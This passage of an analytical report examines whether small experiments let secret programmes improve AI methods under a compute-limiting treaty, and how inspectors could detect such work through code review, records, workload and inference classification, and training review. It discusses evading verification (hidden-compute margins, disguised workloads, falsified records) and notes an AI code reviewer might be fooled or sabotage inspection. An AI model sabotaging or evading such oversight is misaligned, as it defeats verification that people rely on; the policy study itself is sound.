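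| Compute of the Transformer | Times more compute the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 15 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 90 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 540 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3,200 |

Only the first row lies within the range Gundlach and colleagues tested. A researcher who measured a gain of 15 there and assumed it was constant would underestimate the gain at 10^22 FLOP by a factor of about 200.

The other change whose benefit grew with scale corrected a rule for dividing compute between model size and text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. Two years later the "Chinchilla" study found that model size and text should grow at the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the two rules are almost equally efficient at 10^20 FLOP, but the Chinchilla rule is 3.7 times more efficient at 1.3×10^22 and about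 seven times more efficient at 10^23. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of his models. Several developers followed his advice and trained their large models on too little text, so small experiments misled much of the industry.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of a notable model in 2023. The step from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Because gains multiply, they compare the logarithms of these factors, and the two scale-dependent changes, Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, make up 88% of the total. In runs of 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to Moore's law over ten years.

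They conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because researchers confined to small runs would struggle both to recognise the best ideas and to use them. If they are right, small experiments are a less serious gap in run-level inspection.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues ran very small experiments, the final versions of which took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. None of their models had more than 29 million parameters, and the largest runs took on the order of 10^17 FLOP, so they extrapolated over a factor of about 100,000 in compute. They report that if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, the total gain can be anything from 485 to 35,860, even with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed.

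Limited tuning also makes the result less certain. The researchers tried eight learning rates at each model size they tuned and took most other settings from earlier work. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, particularly for LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. Still, an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers gain more from extra compute than LSTMs do. That pattern is therefore fairly certain, but the size of the gain at 10^22 FLOP is a rough guess.

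For inspectors, though, the important detail may be that Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on eight V100s, too few for any inspector to notice. The experiments still showed the Transformer's advantage growing, from about 8-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. The Transformer's inventors didn't need a large run either. Barnett estimates that they used about 4×10^19 FLOP. An idea whose value grows with scale can therefore look promising at small scale, although the size of the benefit at large scale remains uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues knew in hindsight which two designs to compare, but a secret programme would have to measure the trend for every candidate, and could still miss an idea that makes small models worse.

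Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for such ideas by testing the same changes at two sizes. They expected some improvements to help at any scale and others to pay off only with more compute. For each, they measured the compute-equivalent gain over a plain GPT-2-style model, where a figure below 1 means that the change made training less efficient:

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
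|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with faster attention code | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares part of the attention calculation) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A team that tested only the smaller model would have rejected the last two changes. Multi-query attention is now common in large models, mainly because it makes finished models much faster to run. But the results fit the categories less well than Sanderson and colleagues claim. The combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent changes fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, and the supposedly scale-dependent ones only caught up with the plain model. The two sizes are close together and every run stopped at 50,000 steps, so the results cannot show what happens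 in a frontier model.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress but not stop it, because some improvements work at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues would probably agree that such improvements exist but expect little from them. The two groups differ even on mixture-of-experts designs. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at a factor of 7 to 11, mostly in very large models, while Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant factor of two.

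### What careful tuning can recover

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models below about 100 million parameters can support a scaling law if their hyperparameters are tuned thoroughly enough. Many researchers have concluded that models this small are too erratic. Lourie and colleagues estimated scaling laws from models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. With 4 random combinations of hyperparameters at each size, no law was visible. With 16, they could not estimate one reliably, and with 64, a law appeared but predicted larger models poorly. With 256, the predictions were accurate. Choices that researchers often argue about, such as which parameters to count, made much less difference.

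Small models need this effort because good settings for them are rare. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. At 134 million, 28.1% did. The chance that at least one of n random tries lands that close is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the share of good combinations. Four tries succeed 73% of the time on the larger model but only 28% of the time on the smaller one. A comparison with light tuning may therefore show which small model had the luckier settings, and this may be why so many small results have failed to hold up.

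The remedy takes little compute. When training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so one run of a billion-parameter model uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million. A search with 256 runs at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters would take about 5×10^19 FLOP if each model sees 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored could in theory complete some 4,000 such searches a year. The real number would be lower because very small models use chips inefficiently, but still large.

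Lourie and colleagues tried their method on an old dispute about where to put a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers in the network within a workable range. The original design put them after each block of calculation ("post-norm"), and later designs moved them in front ("pre-norm"). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues trained about a thousand post-norm models and about 250 pre-norm models at 4 and 34 million parameters, fitted a scaling law to each design, and tested the laws on models with 134 million parameters. The whole study used as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, the total would be about 6×10^20 FLOP, or two days on eight H100s. No single run would be larger than the first test of AIMuon.

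Pre-norm did better than post-norm over the range of sizes Lourie and colleagues tested, and post-norm was harder to tune at every size. But they could not tell from the scaling laws which would do better in much larger models. The laws predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at some size beyond those tested if each design had its own floor E, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if the two shared a floor. They chose pre-norm because it did better at sizes near those tested and because a design that nobody can tune is of little practical use. The choice was sensible, though they already knew which design the field had settled on.

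The floor, E, is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are far above it, but it dominates the prediction for a very large model. When Lourie and colleagues repeated a fit with separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed closely near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely. They warn that extrapolation compounds small errors in this way, and advise against choosing a design only because it has the lowest predicted loss. Their successful predictions covered about one order of magnitude, while a run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is about six orders of magnitude larger than that of their largest test model.

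### Choosing data and predicting reasoning

Lourie and colleagues limit their claims to changes in the model. Two models with equal loss have much the same abilities when the training data stay the same, but this no longer holds when the data change. That is a serious limit if Anson Ho is right that much of algorithmic progress comes from better data.

Data teams nevertheless rely on small "proxy" models to choose among datasets. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the usual procedure is fragile. Teams normally train the same small model with the same settings on every candidate dataset, but each dataset has its own best settings. In one test on a 125-million-parameter model, a well-known dataset beat a version of itself with more of the duplicates removed, but a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the result.

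Wang and colleagues propose training small models at a much lower learning rate than anyone would use for a real model. Each training step then depends mainly on how well the data match the test text, and less on complicated interactions with the settings. They ranked 23 datasets with the 125-million-parameter model and compared the ranking with one from fully tuned billion-parameter models. When the small model was trained at an ordinary learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly. At the very low rate, their correlation exceeded 0.95. This is a strong result, but the larger models had only eight times as many parameters as the small one.

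Reasoning is harder to study with small models because they can hardly do it. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) shows that a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was erratic and tended to fall during training, while larger models improved steadily. Developers have therefore used proxy models of up to 15 billion parameters. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes about 2×10^22 FLOP, and the draft treaty would allow a run of that size only with approval and monitoring.

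Koh and colleagues get useful information from smaller models by having a frontier model write out its reasoning for each problem, then measuring how well the small model predicts that text. They give more weight to the tokens the frontier model was most confident about. Scores from a one-billion-parameter model tracked the results of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters fairly closely across six tests. In a separate experiment, models below 100 million parameters ranked pairs of datasets correctly about 81% of the time, matching the best earlier method with at most a hundredth of the compute.

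To use this method, a secret programme would need a stronger model to write the reasoning, so the method suits a developer who is catching up but not one trying to surpass every existing model. The programme would also need results from some large models to establish how small-model scores relate to large-model performance. Koh and colleagues found that this relationship carried over from one dataset to another, so a developer might establish it once from existing models and then experiment for a long time without training a large model.

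### Why only a larger run can confirm a result

Even a well-run small experiment cannot prove that its result will hold at larger scale. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, explain this problem in terms borrowed from the social sciences. A careful experiment on small models can show that a change caused an improvement in those models. Whether it would cause the same improvement in a large model is a question of external validity, like asking whether a medicine tested on young adults works for the elderly. More small experiments make the finding about small models more certain, but testing its external validity requires training a larger model.

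Results from small models do not always hold for large ones. DeepSeek's researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousand times less compute. But König and colleagues also cite studies in which predictions failed after the mix of training data or other parts of the recipe changed. Predictions work best for the loss of a larger model trained with a familiar recipe, but the purpose of a research programme is to change the recipe. Some abilities also appear only above a certain size, so researchers cannot study them directly in smaller models.

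This argument is sound, but it does not mean that every secret programme must do a large validation run. A developer can act on a result without confirming it. The larger run also does not have to be close to full size, because a test at a hundred times the original compute rules out many failures, though not all.

### Whether research would adapt to a limit

Everything known about scale comes from a period in which developers expected to have more compute every year. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses two simple models to show why this matters. In the usual model, capability C is the product of the quality of the algorithms, A, and training compute, T:

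C = A × T

Better algorithms then help without limit, even if compute never grows. The appendix contrasts this with an extreme case in which algorithms help only as far as there is compute to exploit them:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000. Under these conditions, a cap on compute would eventually stop progress no matter how clever the researchers were.

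Gundlach and colleagues' findings seem to support the second model, but they may only reflect what developers were looking for while their runs kept growing. If compute stayed scarce, research might turn to small runs, a shift economists call directed technical change. This has already happened to some extent in academic laboratories.

Academic laboratories can also support the opposite view. Thousands of university researchers have worked with small budgets for more than a decade and had good reason to make small runs more efficient. Yet Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency at that scale. Companies with far more money and talent might do better if a treaty limited them to small runs, but nobody has tested this. A government should not assume that improvements under a lasting cap would be as small as past improvements in small runs.

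### What an inspector could expect to see

How much testing at scale an idea needs depends on what kind of idea it is:

| Kind of advance | What small runs can show | Larger run needed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster code for the same calculation | Whether it works and how much time it saves | None, although methods for large clusters need many chips for a short time |
| Changes to parts of a known design, such as an optimizer | Usually the approximate gain, after careful tuning | A medium-sized run to check that training stays stable |
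| A new architecture or a new rule for scaling up | Often that the gain grows, but not how far | A large run, unless the developer is willing to gamble |
| Better training data | A rough ranking of the candidates | A medium-sized run with the final mix |
| Abilities that only large models have | Little, without a stronger model to learn from | A large run |
| Further training of an existing model | Poorly known | No new pre-training run |

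Moonlight is an example of a medium-sized validation run. It used about 10^23 FLOP, and Jingyuan Liu and colleagues had to alter the Muon optimizer for it. Inspectors who look only for runs above 10^24 FLOP would miss a run of that size. At a declared site with ten thousand H100s, the 6% margin for hidden computation that Kimpson, Baker and Graham reported would be enough for about six such runs a month. To catch validation runs, inspectors would need a threshold of 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP and much better accounting of computation.

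Outside declared sites, inspectors have a better chance of slowing a programme down. Sixteen H100s could perform thousands of small searches in a year but only about two runs the size of Moonlight. A hidden laboratory with that many chips would soon have many more promising ideas than it could check. It could test several ideas in one run, so inspectors should not expect a separate validation run for each discovery. But if a combined run failed, the researchers would need more runs to find out which idea caused the failure.

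A state that planned to break an agreement openly might skip validation and treat the forbidden run as the test. This would be risky because, although a change that didn't help would do little harm, one that made training unstable, as hyper-connections did at DeepSeek, could waste the whole run just when rivals were deciding whether to attack. The state would probably use only the methods it trusted most. It might also expect too much of them, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from combining methods was little more than a third of what their individual gains implied. Inspectors who prevented medium-sized runs would therefore make a secret stock of better methods less valuable, even if they never learned what the methods were.

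Inspectors would have much less influence over improvements to existing models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, and the step from DeepSeek's V3 to R1 needed no new pre-training run. Developers have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell how well small tests predict its results. A developer that already has a capable model may be able to test such improvements directly on it. In that case, inspectors could not take advantage of differences between small and large models.

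## What changes when AI systems do the research

A hidden laboratory with sixteen H100s would soon have more ideas than it could test. AI systems could make ideas even easier to produce, because a laboratory with a capable model can run many copies of it as researchers. The copies might choose experiments so well that the laboratory needed far fewer, or they might only add to the experiments waiting for chips, in which case limits on compute would still hold research back.

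### Whether researchers can replace chips

Economists describe the trade-off with a production function:

Y = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight given to compute. The number r determines how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), so when the relative price of compute and labour changes by 1%, a cost-conscious developer changes its ratio of compute to labour by 1/(1 − r)%.

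Suppose that a is 0.5 and K stays at 1 while L rises from 1 to 100. At r = −1, Y rises to (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100)^(−1), or about 2. At r = 0.5, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)^2, or about 30. When r is negative, no amount of labour can lift Y above a^(1/r):

| r | Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
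| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

A hidden laboratory would also have far fewer chips than a leading company. With a hundredth of the compute and a hundred times the labour, research would run at a fiftieth of its former pace if r were −1, at the same pace if r were 0, and 25 times faster if r were 0.5. A limit on chips could therefore severely slow secret research or barely affect it, depending on the value of r, which nobody has measured well.

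Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour can substitute for compute from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If developers responded by using much more compute per researcher, compute and labour are probably good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, or an r of about 0.6. At that value, a hundredfold increase in labour would speed up research about 35-fold.

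Their alternative model counts experiments near the size of a frontier training run instead of raw compute:

E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

where x is how many times smaller than the frontier run an experiment can be and still give a reliable answer. Frontier runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even as chips got cheaper. The elasticity came out at −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

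Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and almost no data on research compute, which they assumed was always a third of training compute. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data could hardly show developers replacing experiments with researchers. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

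For a hidden programme, x may matter more than the elasticity. As long as x is fixed, its value does not affect the estimates. But AI systems that learned to predict large runs from smaller experiments would raise x, and a small cluster would then do the work of a bigger one. Human researchers have already made a modest gain of this kind. Lourie and colleagues found that 256 runs at each size allow predictions that 16 runs do not.

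### The case that compute is a weak bottleneck

Tom Davidson thinks limited chips would hold back AI systems doing research less than most economic evidence implies. His research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), considers a scenario where AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without new hardware. Epoch AI had suggested that this acceleration would fade, citing an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. That elasticity corresponds to an r of about −0.4, so even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold.

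Forethought considers that ceiling implausibly low. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. They could also test ideas on smaller models, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Economists have estimated r from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and have studied the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. In one small survey, eight AI researchers were asked to imagine that all their colleagues became as good as the best one. Their median guess was that progress would speed up sixfold.

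Another argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level of capability. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the frontier count. Forethought answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. But developers' staff and total compute grew throughout that decade, which weakens this answer. A programme limited to a few chips would have the extra researchers but not the extra compute.

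Forethought thinks r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research 6 to 10 times faster, and the disagreement becomes large only with much bigger workforces. In the note, which it describes as rough, Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain in effective training compute within a year without new hardware.

Even if AI speeds up research, the pace may not keep increasing, because ideas become harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues work out when AI's improvement of itself would keep accelerating. They multiply three quantities: how much methods improve for a given increase in research effort, how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when methods improve. The acceleration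 sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because methods and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on an index from Epoch AI, on which a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points. The condition is then

1 × e × 6.5 > 1

where e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index. It has to be at least 0.15, so each point must add about 15%. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and its engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Even if all of that is real, it comes to ln(4) ÷ 16, or about 9% a point. With the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey, it would be only 2 to 4%.

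Cunningham and his colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is growing. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, and research effort still grows threefold, the requirement falls from 15% to about 7%. But research effort has probably grown faster since developers began running large numbers of agents, which would raise the requirement again.

They also expect growth spurts, because AI systems will speed up some parts of the work more than others. If two necessary processes each take half the compute and AI improves only one of them, total compute cannot fall by more than half. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, for example, that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the constraint.

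*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents the newest model of such an acceleration, which separates two effects of progress. Better AI supplies more research labour from each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it cannot show whether limits on chips would work.

### How much research AI systems do now

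OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer hours in total than its people. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

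Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more compute than before. OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of research to rise as quickly as these measures, and says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

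Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale that Epoch AI devised and Anthropic uses. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at that level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at or above AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

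Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today, it warned that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The percentage also doesn't measure how valuable the work was. A company could automate a quarter of its research tasks and still depend on people for the few decisions that determine whether the rest is worth doing.

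An independent test suggests that agents struggle with those decisions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would conference submissions.

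The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to the human researchers', then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model credit unspent. Automated reviewers identified many of the flaws, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

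Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were judging AI work on questions they had answered themselves. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on a larger set of papers. Their questions also differ from much algorithmic research because no single number could show whether the agents had answered them. A researcher who tries a new optimizer on a small model, for example, can tell at once from the loss whether it works. Kirgis and colleagues cite several tests with this kind of numerical measure in which agents beat skilled people, including one on training models at the level of GPT-2. Agents can also reproduce other people's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and reached the benchmark's limit fifteen months later.

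Agents therefore seem able to do much of the tuning and testing in a research programme, but not yet to decide reliably what is worth investigating. Outsiders can say little more than that. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Even private information does not always resolve the uncertainty. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material from the company, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

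### What inspectors would have to look for

When agents do the research, much of the work is running finished models, and the rest is the experiments that the agents start, most of which can be small. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Power meters and network taps that distinguish training from other work would not distinguish running these agents from serving ordinary customers. A cap on R&D compute would also miss the agents unless it counted the chips that run them as well as the chips that run their experiments.

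The Next Web describes a project that shows how little compute research by AI systems can take. Nine Claude agents worked for a total of 800 hours on how to train a stronger model with supervision from a weaker one. They recovered 97% of the performance that such training normally loses, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The agents' work cost about $18,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the same money would pay for a little over three weeks on sixteen H100s, the number that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored. However, the problem had a clear score, which suits agents, and a secret project would need its own copy of a model as good as Claude.

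AI systems will probably first automate research that takes little compute to check. Cunningham and his colleagues expect AI to help more with making finished models run efficiently than with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Confirming that new code does an existing calculation faster doesn't require a larger run, so inspectors are unlikely to notice the gain. But such gains often have a limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. A new architecture needs a larger run, which inspectors are more likely to notice, at least until AI systems can predict the result without that run.

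Restrictions on one model can also push research towards others. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments, and in the following week the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of its class fell by 59%. OpenAI found that work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. An inspector could have correctly confirmed that the restricted work had shrunk, even though the total compute in use had hardly changed.

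Agents leave better records than people, because they produce text and commands that a computer can store, while a human researcher can think through an idea without writing anything down. Anthropic already uses a monitor to check every action on its most-used internal platform before the agent carries it out. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working there at any one time in August, and that the monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about fifty.

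Those monitors look for dangerous behaviour by agents. An inspector would need them to detect forbidden research that the organisation running the agents wanted done, and would have to trust that the organisation had handed over all the records. Classifiers would have to read most of the records, because no inspectorate could employ enough people to do it. But an inspector with complete logs could trace an idea from the first suggestion to the last test, which is impossible with only a count of chip-hours.

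Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. This would ease some of the fears about repression that a ban on research provokes, but it would not remove them, because people write the agents' instructions, and a government that reads everything the agents do also learns what their users are thinking about.

Automation helps a secret project more than it helps the inspectors looking for it. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, because investors would withdraw and most people obey the law. The threat of prison or a damaged career would not deter copies of a model, which could replace researchers who refused to take part. The project would also no longer have to recruit rare experts, whose disappearance from public work might alert its rivals. Three of Baker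 and colleagues' six layers of verification rely on spies or on people who know about a violation. With fewer people involved in the project, there would be fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer sources for spies.

A secret project currently needs people with good judgement as well as chips. Scher writes that once AI systems can do all the research, it will need only compute and a copy of a sufficiently capable model. Companies are unlikely to be able to stop a determined state from stealing such a model, and smaller models can run on consumer hardware. The timing of an agreement matters a great deal because the draft treaty would let people keep using existing models. That concession is much larger if those models can already do research alone.

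Inspectors could look for signs of the change in a declared developer's accounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking capital's share of research spending. If a company keeps spending more on chips and less on salaries while its research continues at the same pace, agents are probably replacing people. Cheaper or more plentiful chips could also shift spending, so inspectors would need to compare the accounts with the agents' logs. They couldn't do this for a secret project, which would provide neither.

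## How research could be inspected in declared laboratories and data centres

A declared developer could show inspectors far more than its accounts and its agents' logs. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether states are complying with a ban on AI research, and 17 of them apply to declared organisations or to chips that inspectors already monitor. The declared organisations he has in mind are those whose permitted work resembles the banned research, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

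Seven of these methods matter most for small experiments. In the table, inference means running a finished model.

| Method | What it collects | Who or what reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Research code, experiment logs, research documents | An AI system, then people if it flags something |
| Auditable records | Meeting notes, code changes, lists of computing jobs | Inspectors, on request |
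| Resident auditors | Whatever they see and hear on site | The auditors |
| Registration of research plans | Proposals for work not yet begun | The inspectorate, perhaps with automated screening |
| Workload classification | Power draw, use of memory, the user's organisation | An automated classifier |
| Inference classification | Prompts, outputs and use of tools | An automated classifier |
| Training review | All the code for training runs on monitored clusters | Inspectors or an automated reviewer |

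### Code, records and people

Code is the best evidence of what an experiment is for. To compare Muon with AdamW, somebody has to write both optimizers and a script that trains the same model with each. Anyone reading the script would see that it was testing for a better training method, while a power meter would show only ten minutes of ordinary work on eight chips. Scher suggests having an AI system screen all the code at a declared organisation. Programmers already use such systems to find bugs and security flaws, and he thinks some of these tools could be adapted to look for restricted research.

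The reviewing system would have to be able to recognise a new method in AI research, and not be fooled by code written to mislead it. Scher adds that it must not sabotage the inspection. A clean review also means little if the developer ran other code that it never submitted. Inspectors could require every job on a declared cluster to use reviewed code, and check this against the site's workload logs. But the 6% margin for hidden computation leaves room for many small tests.

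Developers could also keep records that inspectors could request. Scher thinks companies would accept this more readily than resident auditors, though it gives weaker evidence. One version is a ledger in which the developer cryptographically signs each change to its code. This prevents anyone from rewriting the history later, but the developer could still sign a false entry. Inspectors would therefore compare the records with things they can check independently, such as the company's released products.

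Spot checks work badly when violations are rare. Suppose a laboratory has records of 10,000 experiments and has falsified ten. If inspectors ask for 100 records at random, they have less than a 10% chance of receiving a false one. They would need about 2,600 records to have a 95% chance, and they would still have to recognise the false record.

Resident auditors could ask about what the records leave out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher would place auditors in selected AI laboratories in the same way. Unusual activity is easier to spot at a reactor, which is supposed to do much the same thing every day, than in a research laboratory, which is supposed to do new things. Only a good AI researcher could tell whether new work was permitted. Few people have that skill, and many of them work for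 the companies that need inspecting.

Registering research plans would mainly prevent accidental violations, because researchers would learn before starting whether their proposed work was forbidden. It would also leave violators with fewer excuses. As Scher points out, if forbidden work still took place, either the inspectorate had misjudged a plan or somebody had avoided registering it, which is itself a serious violation.

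Registration is limited because the people who write the plan often do not know where it will lead. The Transformer's designers would have registered a project on machine translation. Waiting for approval could also be a problem for researchers whose next experiment takes ten minutes, because they are not used to such delays in the way that American medical researchers are used to waiting for an ethics board. Scher expects automated screening to be much faster. A laboratory could presumably also register whole projects instead of single runs, but inspectors would learn less from a broad project description about what the researchers tried.

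### What the chips are doing

Cloud providers already monitor how their chips behave to catch unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Inspectors could do something similar for research, using power draw, memory use and the identity of the user. If an agreement banned all new training, they would only have to tell training from inference. Scher thinks most realistic rules would be harder to enforce this way. The draft treaty, for example, leaves training below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted unless its purpose is forbidden, but a small Transformer draws much the same power whether a researcher is training it for a medical application or to test a new optimizer.

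Workload classification may be more useful for deciding where to inspect. A user who trains the same small model hundreds of times with slight changes is probably running a sweep, and an inspector could then ask for the code.

Inference classification goes further by examining what people ask a model to do and what the model does in response. Of the seven methods, it comes closest to detecting when MAIM's red line is crossed, since fully autonomous research would consist largely of finished models planning, writing and interpreting experiments. Many AI companies already screen their traffic for prohibited uses. Scher expects that it would be easy to add AI research to the list but very hard to prove to outsiders that the screening covers everything.

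Users or models might also disguise forbidden work as something else. Running a model takes so few chips that somebody could use an unmonitored cluster. Scher concludes that this method would give high confidence only if inspectors applied it to nearly every relevant cluster in the world.

A blunter rule would allow monitored chips to run only approved models. Inspectors would not have to read prompts, but they would have to decide which models cannot do restricted research or reliably refuse to do it. Nobody can currently establish either with much confidence. The nearest precedent Scher can find is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

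### Keeping new methods off the large clusters

None of this helps if the discovery happens in a laboratory that inspectors do not know about. Scher therefore proposes that anyone training a model on a large monitored cluster submit all the code, so that reviewers can check that every method in it is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The reviewers would not need to find out who had made a discovery or where. A group that had found a better optimizer on sixteen hidden chips could not use it on ten thousand declared ones without showing it to the reviewers.

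Suppose this group has cut the compute needed to train any given model tenfold. Sixteen H100s perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year, so a year's work with the new method would be equivalent to 2×10^24 FLOP with the old one, about half of what DeepSeek is thought to have used for V3. Ten thousand H100s using the new method would do the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP in a month, fifty times what the sixteen would do in a year. The review would keep the discovery on hardware too small to exploit it fully, though it would not make the discovery harmless.

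The training review is therefore the most important of the seven methods for small experiments. The others depend on picking out a job that lasts minutes from thousands of similar ones. The training review can miss all of those jobs and still detect the result, provided that the developer eventually needs a large cluster. The draft treaty's list of approved techniques is one way to carry out such a review.

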